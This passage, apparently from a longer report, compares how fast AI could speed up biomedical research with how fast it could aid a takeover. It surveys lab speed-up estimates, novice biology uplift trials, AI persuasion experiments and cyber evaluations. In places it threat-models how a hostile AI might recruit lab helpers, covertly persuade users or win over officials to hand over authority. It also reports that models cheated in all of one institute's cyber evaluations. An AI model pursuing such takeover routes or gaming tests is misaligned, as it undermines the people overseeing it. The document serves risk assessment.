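The record in medicine looks somewhat similar. A review by Sahni (2023) found that health care was behind other industries in using AI, and many doctors who use it do so to transcribe their notes. Doctors and fraudsters both seem to have started with preparation and paperwork. These studies don't measure the two groups on the same scale, so they can't show which has adopted AI faster, but they give little support to the idea that criminals are far ahead.

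A government can adopt new technology quickly in one area and slowly in another. The US government was buying AI for its military while its air traffic controllers still worked with mid-20th-century technology. A small group trying to seize power with AI would choose its own tools, so it would probably adopt AI more like the military than like air traffic control.

Unlike these adopters, a hostile AI does not need to learn how to use AI. Fraudsters spent years working out what ChatGPT was good for, but that is weak evidence of how quickly a hostile AI could write code or plan an attack. Their record may be more relevant to later steps, such as getting money out of a fraud. That usually means dealing with banks and with people who might report the fraud or refuse to take part, and an AI would have to deal with them too.

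## Laboratory experiments and experts' estimates of faster biology

A research group that adopts AI on the day of its release still has to grow cells and wait for measurements. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) estimate how much faster AI could make a whole research project. They divide a project into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publishing the results. They classify only one task, carrying out the experiment, as physical and the other eight, including ethics approval and peer review, as cognitive.

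They collected 20 measurements of AI speed-ups from 16 publications up to March 2025 and found two clusters. In one, AI sped up tasks less than threefold. In the other, which came from highly automated systems, it sped up physical tasks more than tenfold and cognitive tasks more than fiftyfold. Based on these clusters, they chose a twofold speed-up for the AI of the time. For future AI, they chose maximum speed-ups of 25 times for physical tasks and 100 times for cognitive ones.

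AI and robots have sped up some tasks more than whole projects. One AI system wrote encyclopedia-style articles in eight minutes, while human editors report needing 10 to 40 hours. A robot chemist ran 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times the pace of a person who needs half a day for each. But it did so by handling 16 samples at once and running day and night, so no single experiment finished 40 times sooner. One team using AI for protein engineering took six months, including shipping delays, for a project that normally takes 6 to 12. The team thought one or two weeks would be possible if everything ran continuously.

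### A three-year project

To combine the estimates, Hebenstreit and colleagues use a simple formula:

total time = compressible time ÷ speed-up + time that nobody can compress

Their example is a 36-month project, about the length of a PhD. It has 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of physical work, and three of the physical months are biological waiting that AI does not shorten. The table shows how many months the project takes in each case.

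| | Physical work as now | Physical work 2 times as fast | Physical work 25 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work as now | 36 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Cognitive work 2 times as fast | 24 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| Cognitive work 100 times as fast | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

With both speedups at their ceilings, the project runs 10 times as fast, and the three months of waiting make up 83% of the remaining time. Amdahl's law applies to the project's time as it did to research spending, so even infinitely fast thinking and robots would only cut the project to three months.

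The tenfold figure depends on counting ethics approval and publication as cognitive work. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite studies in which ethics approval took an average of 50 to 138 days, and in which preprints took an average of 199 days to appear in a journal. In one study, peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on each round. Most of that time is spent waiting for other people. If nine of the 24 months counted as cognitive work were spent on such waiting and did not shrink, the fastest version of the project would take 12.5 months instead of 3.6, and the speed-up would fall from 10 to about 3.

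The estimates could also be too low, because they cover only the methods that biologists use now. Hebenstreit and colleagues don't consider that AI might replace some experiments with simulations, or choose experiments so well that a project needs fewer. Either change would shorten the three months that their formula holds fixed.

### What eight researchers can support

Eight senior researchers then judged the two ceilings in an online questionnaire. Each had led a biomedical study published in a major journal, such as *Nature* or *Immunity*, and answered with that project in mind. The projects had taken six years on average, and cognitive tasks took up 73% of that time.

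Most of the eight experts thought the ceilings were too high for the core scientific tasks. All seven who answered the question about designing experiments thought so, as did seven of eight on generating hypotheses and seven of eight on carrying out experiments. They were more open to large speed-ups in paperwork. Four of seven thought a hundredfold speed-up was plausible for ethics approval, as did four of eight for writing papers.

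Hebenstreit and colleagues report that all eight researchers identified the scientific community's uptake of new tools as a critical bottleneck, but only two rated it a crucial limit. Four rated it a major limit and two a moderate one.

Eight answers are too few to show what biologists in general believe. Even if eight randomly chosen biologists all agreed, about a third of the profession could still disagree. These eight were not chosen at random, and they saw a summary of the published speed-ups before they answered, which may have influenced them.

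The answers are more useful as evidence of what took time in the researchers' own work. One researcher wrote that taking blood from 200 people simply takes a certain amount of time. Another had to measure an effect three months after a treatment, a wait that no AI could have shortened. The eight researchers are less reliable on how well a future AI will generate hypotheses, because nobody has yet worked with the kind of system the questionnaire described. AI's record in mathematics since the questionnaire gives some reason to doubt that good ideas will stay scarce.

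*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026), an essay from Los Alamos National Laboratory, starts from the opposite assumption, that AI does nearly all computer-based scientific work better than people. Like Tomašev and colleagues, DeBardeleben concludes that experiments would then be the scarce part of science. The essay adds three other scarce parts: choosing which ideas to test, establishing what the results support, and having someone accountable for acting on them. One objection is that a capable AI would also make choosing and checking easier. DeBardeleben accepts this but answers that reasoning alone cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made.

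### Proteins designed by a general-purpose model

In November 2026, OpenAI tested how well a general-purpose model could do a task that biologists usually give to specialised software. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes experiments in which GPT-6.2 designed small proteins meant to attach to particular places on five target molecules. Such proteins could become drugs, for example ones that block a signal that helps a cancer escape the immune system.

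GPT-6.2 wrote code to generate three-dimensional protein shapes. Specialised models then proposed chemical sequences that would fold into those shapes and helped to choose which candidates to make. OpenAI's partner Onava made and tested 322 candidates. According to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026), 35 of them (10.9%) attached to their targets, including 18 for one target and only one for another.

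The model did better when it started from proteins that already worked. It redesigned the parts of a set of small antibodies that attach to the target, and 128 of the 182 new versions still attached. When it had to supply sequences for three entirely new shapes, 14 of 107 proteins attached.

An 11% success rate is useful because a laboratory can test hundreds of candidates and needs only a few good ones. OpenAI acknowledges that an earlier study of RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported higher rates, although the comparison depends on how strictly each team filtered its candidates and what it counted as binding. The main advance is that researchers can move from one design task to another by rewriting a prompt, without learning or retraining a different program for each.

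Some scientists suspect that language models partly reproduce proteins from their training data, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, which summarises a report in *Nature*. OpenAI's evidence against this includes two sequences that its model proposed for the same new shape. They differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding.

Attaching to a target is also an early step. Kasanmascheff points out in *OpenAI: GPT-6.2 AI Helped Design Proteins That Bound to Targets* that a protein can attach to a molecule without changing what the molecule does. Researchers still have to find out whether these proteins are stable, whether they stick to anything else and what they do in a living body. So AI made the design step faster and easier but did not change the tests that follow, and human trials would come after those. When OpenAI described an earlier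 protein model, it wrote that tests on a computer are often of limited value because better scores may not mean better results in the real world.

### Laboratories that AI can run

Other experiments let AI choose both the first design and the next test. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 devised changes that made a routine procedure for copying DNA 79 times as efficient. The result shows that a language model can improve a method that biologists have used for years. But a more efficient procedure is not necessarily faster, and a large gain in one procedure does little for a project that spends most of its time on other steps.

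A larger test connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. The goal was to make protein more cheaply in a mixture that contains the working parts of cells but no living cells. GPT-5 designed the experiments, robots carried them out, and GPT-5 analysed the data to plan the next round. OpenAI reports that the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates in six rounds. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the technical paper on the project, reports a 40% lower cost per gram and 27% more protein per litre than the previous best method. After GPT-5 gained access to a web browser and relevant papers, it needed three rounds to beat the previous best.

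The project took six months, according to R&D World, so a round took about a month on average. The model's reasoning probably took up very little of that time. The robots could test about 6,000 mixtures at once in each round. Testing so many at once helps a great deal with a problem like this one, which has many possible recipes and a quick measurement for each. It would help less in a study that has to follow the same animals for a year.

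The choice of task also made the work easier, because a mixture without living cells removes the wait for cells to grow, and robots can repeat the same small reaction thousands of times. DeBardeleben expects automated laboratories to help most where people can standardise the samples, procedures and instruments, and less where research depends on unique observations or large facilities.

These experiments support the lower estimates of Hebenstreit and colleagues better than the ceilings. Design, analysis and liquid handling have all become faster, at least in favourable cases. Building and booking laboratories, growing living things and finding out what a molecule does in a body have not sped up in the same way.

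### Trials with novices

The skills for making a medicine can also help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers can't test weapon-making safely, so they give people harmless tasks that require similar skills and compare those who have AI with those who don't.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) organised the largest trial of this kind and described it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks. The organisers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the best language models of the time, with the models' safety filters switched off, and gave the other 76 access to only the internet. The participants received training only in safety and, before they were split into groups, in how to use a language model.

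Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The first rate is 0.79 times the second, but because so few people succeeded, the 95% interval for that ratio is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

The organisers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, far higher than the actual rates. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. It is therefore good evidence that these models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks, but weak evidence that the models made no difference.

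The AI group did somewhat better on smaller steps. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the organisers tracked, people with AI were more likely to get that far. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success at a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

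Earlier laboratory trials were much smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two from 2025. One, run by Anthropic with eight people, found no evidence of uplift. The other had ten people, and its results leaned in favour of AI, but the sample was too small to be conclusive.

Experts had expected a bigger effect. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the outcome. They forecast that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% would with it. Both forecasts were too high, and the one for the group with AI was further off. This is a reason to be cautious about experts' estimates of AI's effect in the laboratory, including those that predict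 danger.

### Why good answers did not become good laboratory work

The same generation of models did very well on written and computer-based tests. One of the trial's organisers notes, in an account published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), that OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a study in which novices worked on eight sets of biology problems that needed only a computer, for up to 13 hours each. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets for which the study had expert scores.

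The gap between these results is close to what the research models predict, since AI helped much more when the whole task could be done on a computer. But one study measured accuracy and the other measured completed laboratory work, so their ratios do not show exactly how much of AI's benefit is lost in laboratory work.

Part of the difficulty in the laboratory came from how people and models communicated, which could improve. The models often recommended the wrong materials, and novices have little basis for noticing such errors. Two-fifths of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because videos show how to do the work by hand. In Zhang's study, models working alone often did better than novices who used them, which suggests that people were not using the models as well as they could, even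 on desk-based tasks.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology might gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The novice trial therefore doesn't establish a limit on what a trained person could do. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* calls for trials with experts and for new trials every six months. It adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effect.

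The models have also improved. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that, on three of the group's four tests of biological knowledge, a model from June 2026 scored higher than any it had tested before. Laboratory trials have lagged behind. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small November trial in which novices wrote plans but did no laboratory work. Its results were not statistically significant, and Reflection was still at an early stage of its first wet-lab trials. The best laboratory evidence is therefore more than a year old, and today's models might help a novice considerably more.

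### Whether a laboratory slows an attacker as much as a drug company

A lack of hands-on laboratory skill probably holds back an untrained attacker more than it holds back a drug company. The company hires people who already have the skill, so it loses little when AI teaches laboratory work poorly. Someone working alone or in secret can't easily hire them. For a trained group of attackers, a lack of skill may be only a minor obstacle, with or without AI.

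Drug companies and attackers both have to wait for cells to divide, and both lose time when an experiment fails. But a drug company is nearly always looking for something new, while an attacker may not need to discover anything and can skip the ten years of human trials and regulatory review.

The 36-month project gives a rough idea of how much time this freedom saves as AI improves. Suppose again that ethics approval and publication take nine of the months, and that a second group does the same work without them. Without AI, the second group needs 27 months, a quarter less time. If AI speeds up everything else to the ceilings, the second group needs 3.5 months and the first 12.5, so skipping approval and publication saves almost three-quarters of the time. These numbers are for an ordinary research project, not a weapon, but the pattern matches Luuk's simulation, in which slow approvals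 held back the fastest agents the most.

That advantage assumes that the second group has a laboratory as good as the first group's. If the second group can't openly buy or rent automated equipment and so has to do its physical work at today's speed, it needs 12.2 months under these assumptions. That is almost exactly as long as the first group, which has the robots but waits for approval, so the slower lab work roughly cancels the time saved by ignoring the rules.

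Drug candidates that look good in the laboratory often turn out not to work in people. An attacker who skips human trials doesn't know whether a laboratory result will carry over. This makes any one attempt less reliable without making it slower, and an attacker may be willing to accept a chance of failure that no drug company could.

A hostile AI would have the knowledge that the novices lacked, but it would be short of people to do the lab work. It could watch a helper through a camera and correct mistakes as they happened, instead of waiting for the helper to ask the right question. No published trial has tested that arrangement. The helper would still have to learn the physical skills, and could refuse to help or report the AI.

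Automation could remove the need for a skilled helper in both beneficial and harmful experiments. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents in biology, includes a demonstration in which a laboratory robot successfully carried out instructions written by a model. Its developers conclude that such agents could speed up medical research and lower the level of expertise needed for misuse. Unlike a chatbot, a robot laboratory has an owner who can ask what an experiment is for, refuse to run it and keep a record. Hebenstreit and colleagues want countries to agree on common monitoring of biological laboratory automation, which would preserve this oversight as the machines spread.

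## Experiments on persuasion by AI

Persuasion requires only somebody willing to read or listen, not a laboratory or robots. It is also fairly easy to study, because researchers can ask an AI to argue for a policy or a charity and measure whether people change their minds or give money.

### How the experiments work

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI with that of several groups of people. Each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly matched them with an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. The two exchanged text messages for a median of 14 minutes, and the participant rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Because the matching was random, the researchers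 could attribute differences in the later ratings to the conversations.

On a scale like this, an effect of 10 percentage points means that the average rating was 10 points higher than in the control group, for example 50 instead of 40. It doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides. In experiments that measure a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone signs a petition, an effect of 10 points means that ten more people in every hundred signed.

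The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent an average of eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many later made a second attempt, after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

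| Persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Of the participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person.

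The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect very well, whether or not the claims were true, and participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones.

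### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Probably the largest set of experiments so far involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. In it, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, varied the models, their training and their instructions:

- A model trained with ten times as much computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive. By the same trend, a hundred times as much would add 3.2 points.
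- Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.
- A small, freely available model went from about 6 points to 9 when a second model chose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies. That made it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o.
- Telling a model to use facts and evidence gave an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive.
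- Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average.

The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

As a rough estimate, the marginal returns to intelligence in persuasion seem low. Among humans, too, world-class debaters moved opinions only 3.6 points further than random members of the public did. This may be because most people will change their opinions only so much in 15 minutes, whoever is talking to them. But the trend comes from models released by early 2025, and it could change if later models learn to do something that neither debaters nor today's chatbots can. The gain from choosing among replies is more worrying in the short term because it takes little computing power, though anyone who wanted to argue back could use the same method.

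Researchers disagree about how much more persuasive a conversation is than a single message. In the 2025 experiments, a chat was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that neither dialogue nor tailoring was much more persuasive than a single generic message. If they are right, an AI could persuade people almost as well with messages, which are much easier to spread than conversations.

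### From opinions to actions

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also tested whether AI could get people to give money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' increase of 6.6 pence.

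In other experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the next. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found almost no correlation between how much a method changed opinions and how many signatures it produced. Of eight strategies, giving people information about the issue was among the best for changing their minds but the worst for getting them to sign.

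Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. An AI looking for helpers might therefore have more success with people who already sympathise with its stated cause than with people who oppose it.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports experiments in which an AI instructed to weaken people's political views made them less confident in those views for up to 21 days. Instructing the AI to strengthen their views had no detectable effect. Doubt may therefore be easier to create than commitment. Doubt could make people slower to resist a takeover, but an AI would need their commitment if it relied on them to take risks for it.

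These experiments show that AI can influence behaviour as well as survey answers. But signing a petition or giving up a £1 bonus is a very small sacrifice, so the experiments don't show whether AI could get someone to break a law or disobey an employer.

### Getting people to listen

Nearly all the participants so far were paid to have the conversation, but outside an experiment people have to want to have it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of getting them to do so. In its survey experiments, a chatbot and a campaign video each raised support for a policy by about 13 points at first and about 5 points five weeks later. The researchers then tried to recruit people to talk to a chatbot and divided the cost of each conversation by the lasting 5-point effect.

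| Method | Cost of reaching one person | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram advertisement for the chatbot | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid survey platform | $2.39 | $48 |
| Video advertisement | $0.05 | $100 |

Chatbots look cheaper here mainly because Chen and colleagues assumed that a video has only 1% of its experimental effect in real life, where people barely watch it, but that a chatbot keeps all of its effect. The 1% was the lowest guess among 12 experts they surveyed. The median guess was 14%, which would lower the cost of the video to about $7 per person persuaded and make it far cheaper than any of the chatbot methods.

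Persuading people on a large scale is harder. Of 8,253 people who saw the paid advertisement, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 people, or one in 2,300 of those who saw it.

Campaigns had a similar response rate in 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one Democratic firm sent over 3 million text messages, and a little over 1% of them, about 35,000, led to conversations between voters and its AI. If these conversations had the same lasting effect of 5 points, they would have persuaded about 1,750 people.

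Better models improve only part of this process. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that they were more persuasive than campaign advertisements, which the models in the earlier study had only matched. But if 99 people in 100 ignore the invitation, making a model twice as persuasive affects only the one who accepts. Felix Simon, an Oxford researcher, also argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them.

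### Eight weeks of hidden argument

A chatbot that people already use could avoid the problem of getting their attention by slipping its arguments into ordinary conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that, without telling them, argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation.

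Eight weeks of hidden arguments changed people's views by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation changed them by 21 points. On the full attitude scale, the open conversation had about ten times the effect (0.36 standard deviations compared with 0.034).

This is the best evidence that ordinary persuasion experiments overstate what AI would do in daily life. But the chatbot had to wait for people to raise the subject, and they may not often ask a chatbot about economic policy, so this evidence doesn't show that people resist hidden arguments. A chatbot that steered conversations towards the subject might have a larger effect, but users would be more likely to notice.

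Even a shift of one percentage point could matter if one company's chatbot reached most voters. Among 100 million users, that would be a million people, enough to decide a close election. A small group that controlled a popular chatbot, or an AI that ran inside one, would already have the audience that political campaigns pay to reach. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warn that when rival campaigns all use the best AI, power may pass to the companies that decide what their models will argue for.

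### Fading effects and opposing arguments

The effects of a conversation shrink over time. In the 2025 experiments, 36–42% of the effect remained after a month. In a follow-up to the experiment with debaters, a median of ten months after most of the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People who had talked to the AI about Save the Children were no more likely to give a new bonus to the charity about four and a half months later.

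To keep public support, an AI would therefore have to keep returning to the same people. Researchers don't yet know whether repeated open conversations would have a cumulative effect or people would tire of them.

Participants in the experiments heard one side, but in an election they would also hear from its rivals. Studies of real elections come a little closer to this, since participants had been hearing from the candidates for months. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes one with more than 2,000 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. About six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, roughly four times the effect of a typical political advertisement. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland moved opposition supporters by up to 10 points, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots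 can influence voters* (2025). About one in ten respondents in those two countries changed how they intended to vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States.

So far, AI's persuasive effect is hard to see in election results. Spending on AI-generated advertisements rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million for the US midterm elections of November 2026, as CNA reports in *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*. Republicans paid for most of them, but the Democrats won easily, as many polls had predicted. Three groups of China-linked accounts drew attention mainly from one another. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli concludes that AI's success in studies does not carry over to the real world.

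The midterms don't provide enough evidence for that conclusion. An election has no control group, so the Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. Most of the money also went to videos, whereas AI's largest measured effects come from conversations. And an effective covert campaign might have gone undetected.

### Which of Amodei's limits apply

Amodei lists communication with people among the activities limited by the speed of the outside world. In a 14-minute conversation like those in the experiments, the AI spends only seconds writing and the rest of the time waiting for the other person to read and type. A model a thousand times as fast would therefore finish at about the same time. But it could hold millions of conversations at once, so talking to a million people need not take longer than talking to one, provided they all agree.

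An AI can also quickly learn what persuades people, at least in the short term. The model that chose among replies was trained on 56,283 conversations, each of which gave a result within minutes. Such results are a surrogate endpoint, like bone density in an osteoporosis trial, and can mislead. An AI that judged its strategies by changes in opinion would have favoured the one that produced the fewest signatures. It would need a year to learn which strategies change behaviour for that long.

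The constraints that people impose, Amodei's fourth limit, are the strongest limit here, and an AI would escape little of it by breaking rules. Some governments, for example, want AI messages to carry a label. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* describes an experiment with 1,601 Americans in which arguments moved opinions by nearly 10 points whether the label named an AI, a human expert or nobody. Chen and colleagues likewise found no difference between a chatbot that said it was an AI and one that claimed to be human. An attacker would therefore gain little by hiding the label, and would still be limited by people's freedom to close the chat window. Teaching may protect people better than labels, since *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a brief lesson about AI helps people resist such persuasion.

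Persuasion can also ease the limits on AI's benefits. An AI that can triple the effect of a charity appeal might help recruit volunteers for clinical trials. If it could talk officials into giving up authority, it could presumably talk regulators into accepting shorter trials. Persuasion may therefore favor takeover over medicine less than it seems to, because slow institutions are made up of people who can be persuaded to move faster.

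### Winning over a few people with power

A takeover might depend less on public opinion than on persuading a few people, such as a minister, a general or the head of a power company. With so few targets, getting their attention would largely stop being a problem. An AI could spend months trying to persuade one person, and an official who already uses it for advice would be listening to it every day.

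*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports the experiment most like this situation. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when participants knew that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Human advisers who were paid to persuade had less effect. These results are concerning because officials also rely on advisers for technical decisions that they can't easily check.

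But a minister has much more to lose than someone choosing a virtual fund, and has colleagues, lawyers and rivals who will question the decision. The persuaders in the experiments were strangers to their listeners, whereas a minister may have come to trust their human advisers over years. AI's lead over human persuaders also seems to be slightly smaller among people who know more about an issue. It was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little and 5.4 among those who knew more.

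The averages in these experiments are also hard to apply to a particular person. An AI that can use any helper may keep asking people until one agrees, though each of them could report it. If it needs a particular official, it has to persuade that person. An average shift of 13 points on an attitude scale can't be used to estimate the chance of success in either case, since a general can come to think better of an AI and still not give it any command.

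None of these experiments tested whether an AI could persuade an official to hand over real authority. Researchers could come closer to testing this by giving experienced officials a realistic exercise, with colleagues to consult and a reputation to protect, and letting an AI spend several weeks arguing for more control. They would also need to follow up with the officials months later, because an official who had changed their mind by then might try to take the authority back.

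## Tests and incidents of AI in cyberattack

Software is the clearest case of a field where waiting for test results does little to hold back a more intelligent researcher. An AI that wants to break into a program can attack its own copy, often learn within seconds whether the attempt worked, then change the attempt and run it again. It can do this on thousands of copies at once. An AI that wanted a minister's support, by comparison, might wait weeks to learn whether an argument had worked.

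People are often the slower part of the process. Anthropic had its model Claude search the Firefox browser's code for flaws. While staff were checking and reporting the first flaw, Claude found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. The team eventually scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent 112 reports to Mozilla, Firefox's developer.

Some results take longer to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that anyone can confirm a complete attack by running it, but that human experts may be needed to check a subtler result. An attack that works on the attacker's own copy of a system can still fail on a real network, which its owner may have set up differently and may be watching.

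### What the tests ask

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, uses a set of 95 hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. The tasks include finding flaws in websites and taking programs apart to see how they work. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in 2025. By spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The slightly older GPT-5.4 completed 52.4%.

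AISI also estimates how long each task would take a human expert, and uses this to estimate the length of the longest tasks a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that it was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, or almost a sixfold increase each year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. The test is now almost too easy to measure these models' limits, because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even though AISI limited how much text it could process.

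Real attacks combine many such tasks, so AISI also builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges. One imitates a company's network of about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to complete. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The other range imitates an industrial control system. No model had completed it before the same version of Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

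These networks are small and undefended, and the test begins after the attacker has got in. Nobody disconnects a machine, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI acknowledges that the results do not show how well the models would do against defended systems, and it is building harder test networks with active defences. AISI has also found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

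Newer models are probably more capable than these scores suggest. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that it would at first offer the model's strongest hacking abilities only to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

Recent measurements support Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that downloadable models are only months behind the best ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates the gap in hacking ability at 6 to 7 months. In July, AISI put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. Once people download a model, its developer can't monitor what they do with it or take it back.

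### The race after a fix

A security fix protects only the machines that install it, and publishing it gives attackers a clue to the flaw. Turning that clue into a working attack used to be slow, specialised work. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published a fix. Of 25 flaws that the security firm Mandiant studied in 2020, 16 took a month or more to exploit.

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, tested how quickly Anthropic's models could turn security fixes into working attacks. Mythos Preview received 18 fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine and built working attacks for eight of the flaws in about 12 hours. It then received 21 fixes for the core of Windows, this time without the source code, and built eight attacks at an average cost of about $2,000. The slowest Windows attack took 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's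 Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

Defenders take much longer to deliver fixes. Microsoft's automatic update service for businesses typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of an organisation's machines, and it doesn't force them to restart until day 11. After a fix became visible in Firefox's public code, users waited a median of 19 days for the release that contained it. Mozilla has since moved from monthly to roughly weekly updates.

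The experiment tested only one step of an attack. The Firefox tests used the browser's JavaScript engine by itself, and the Windows flaws help only someone who can already run programs on the machine. A real attacker also has to find targets, deliver the attack and avoid detection. Even so, the step the experiment tested used to depend on a small number of experts. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, could also turn unreleased Firefox fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each.

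### Attacks in which AI did most of the work

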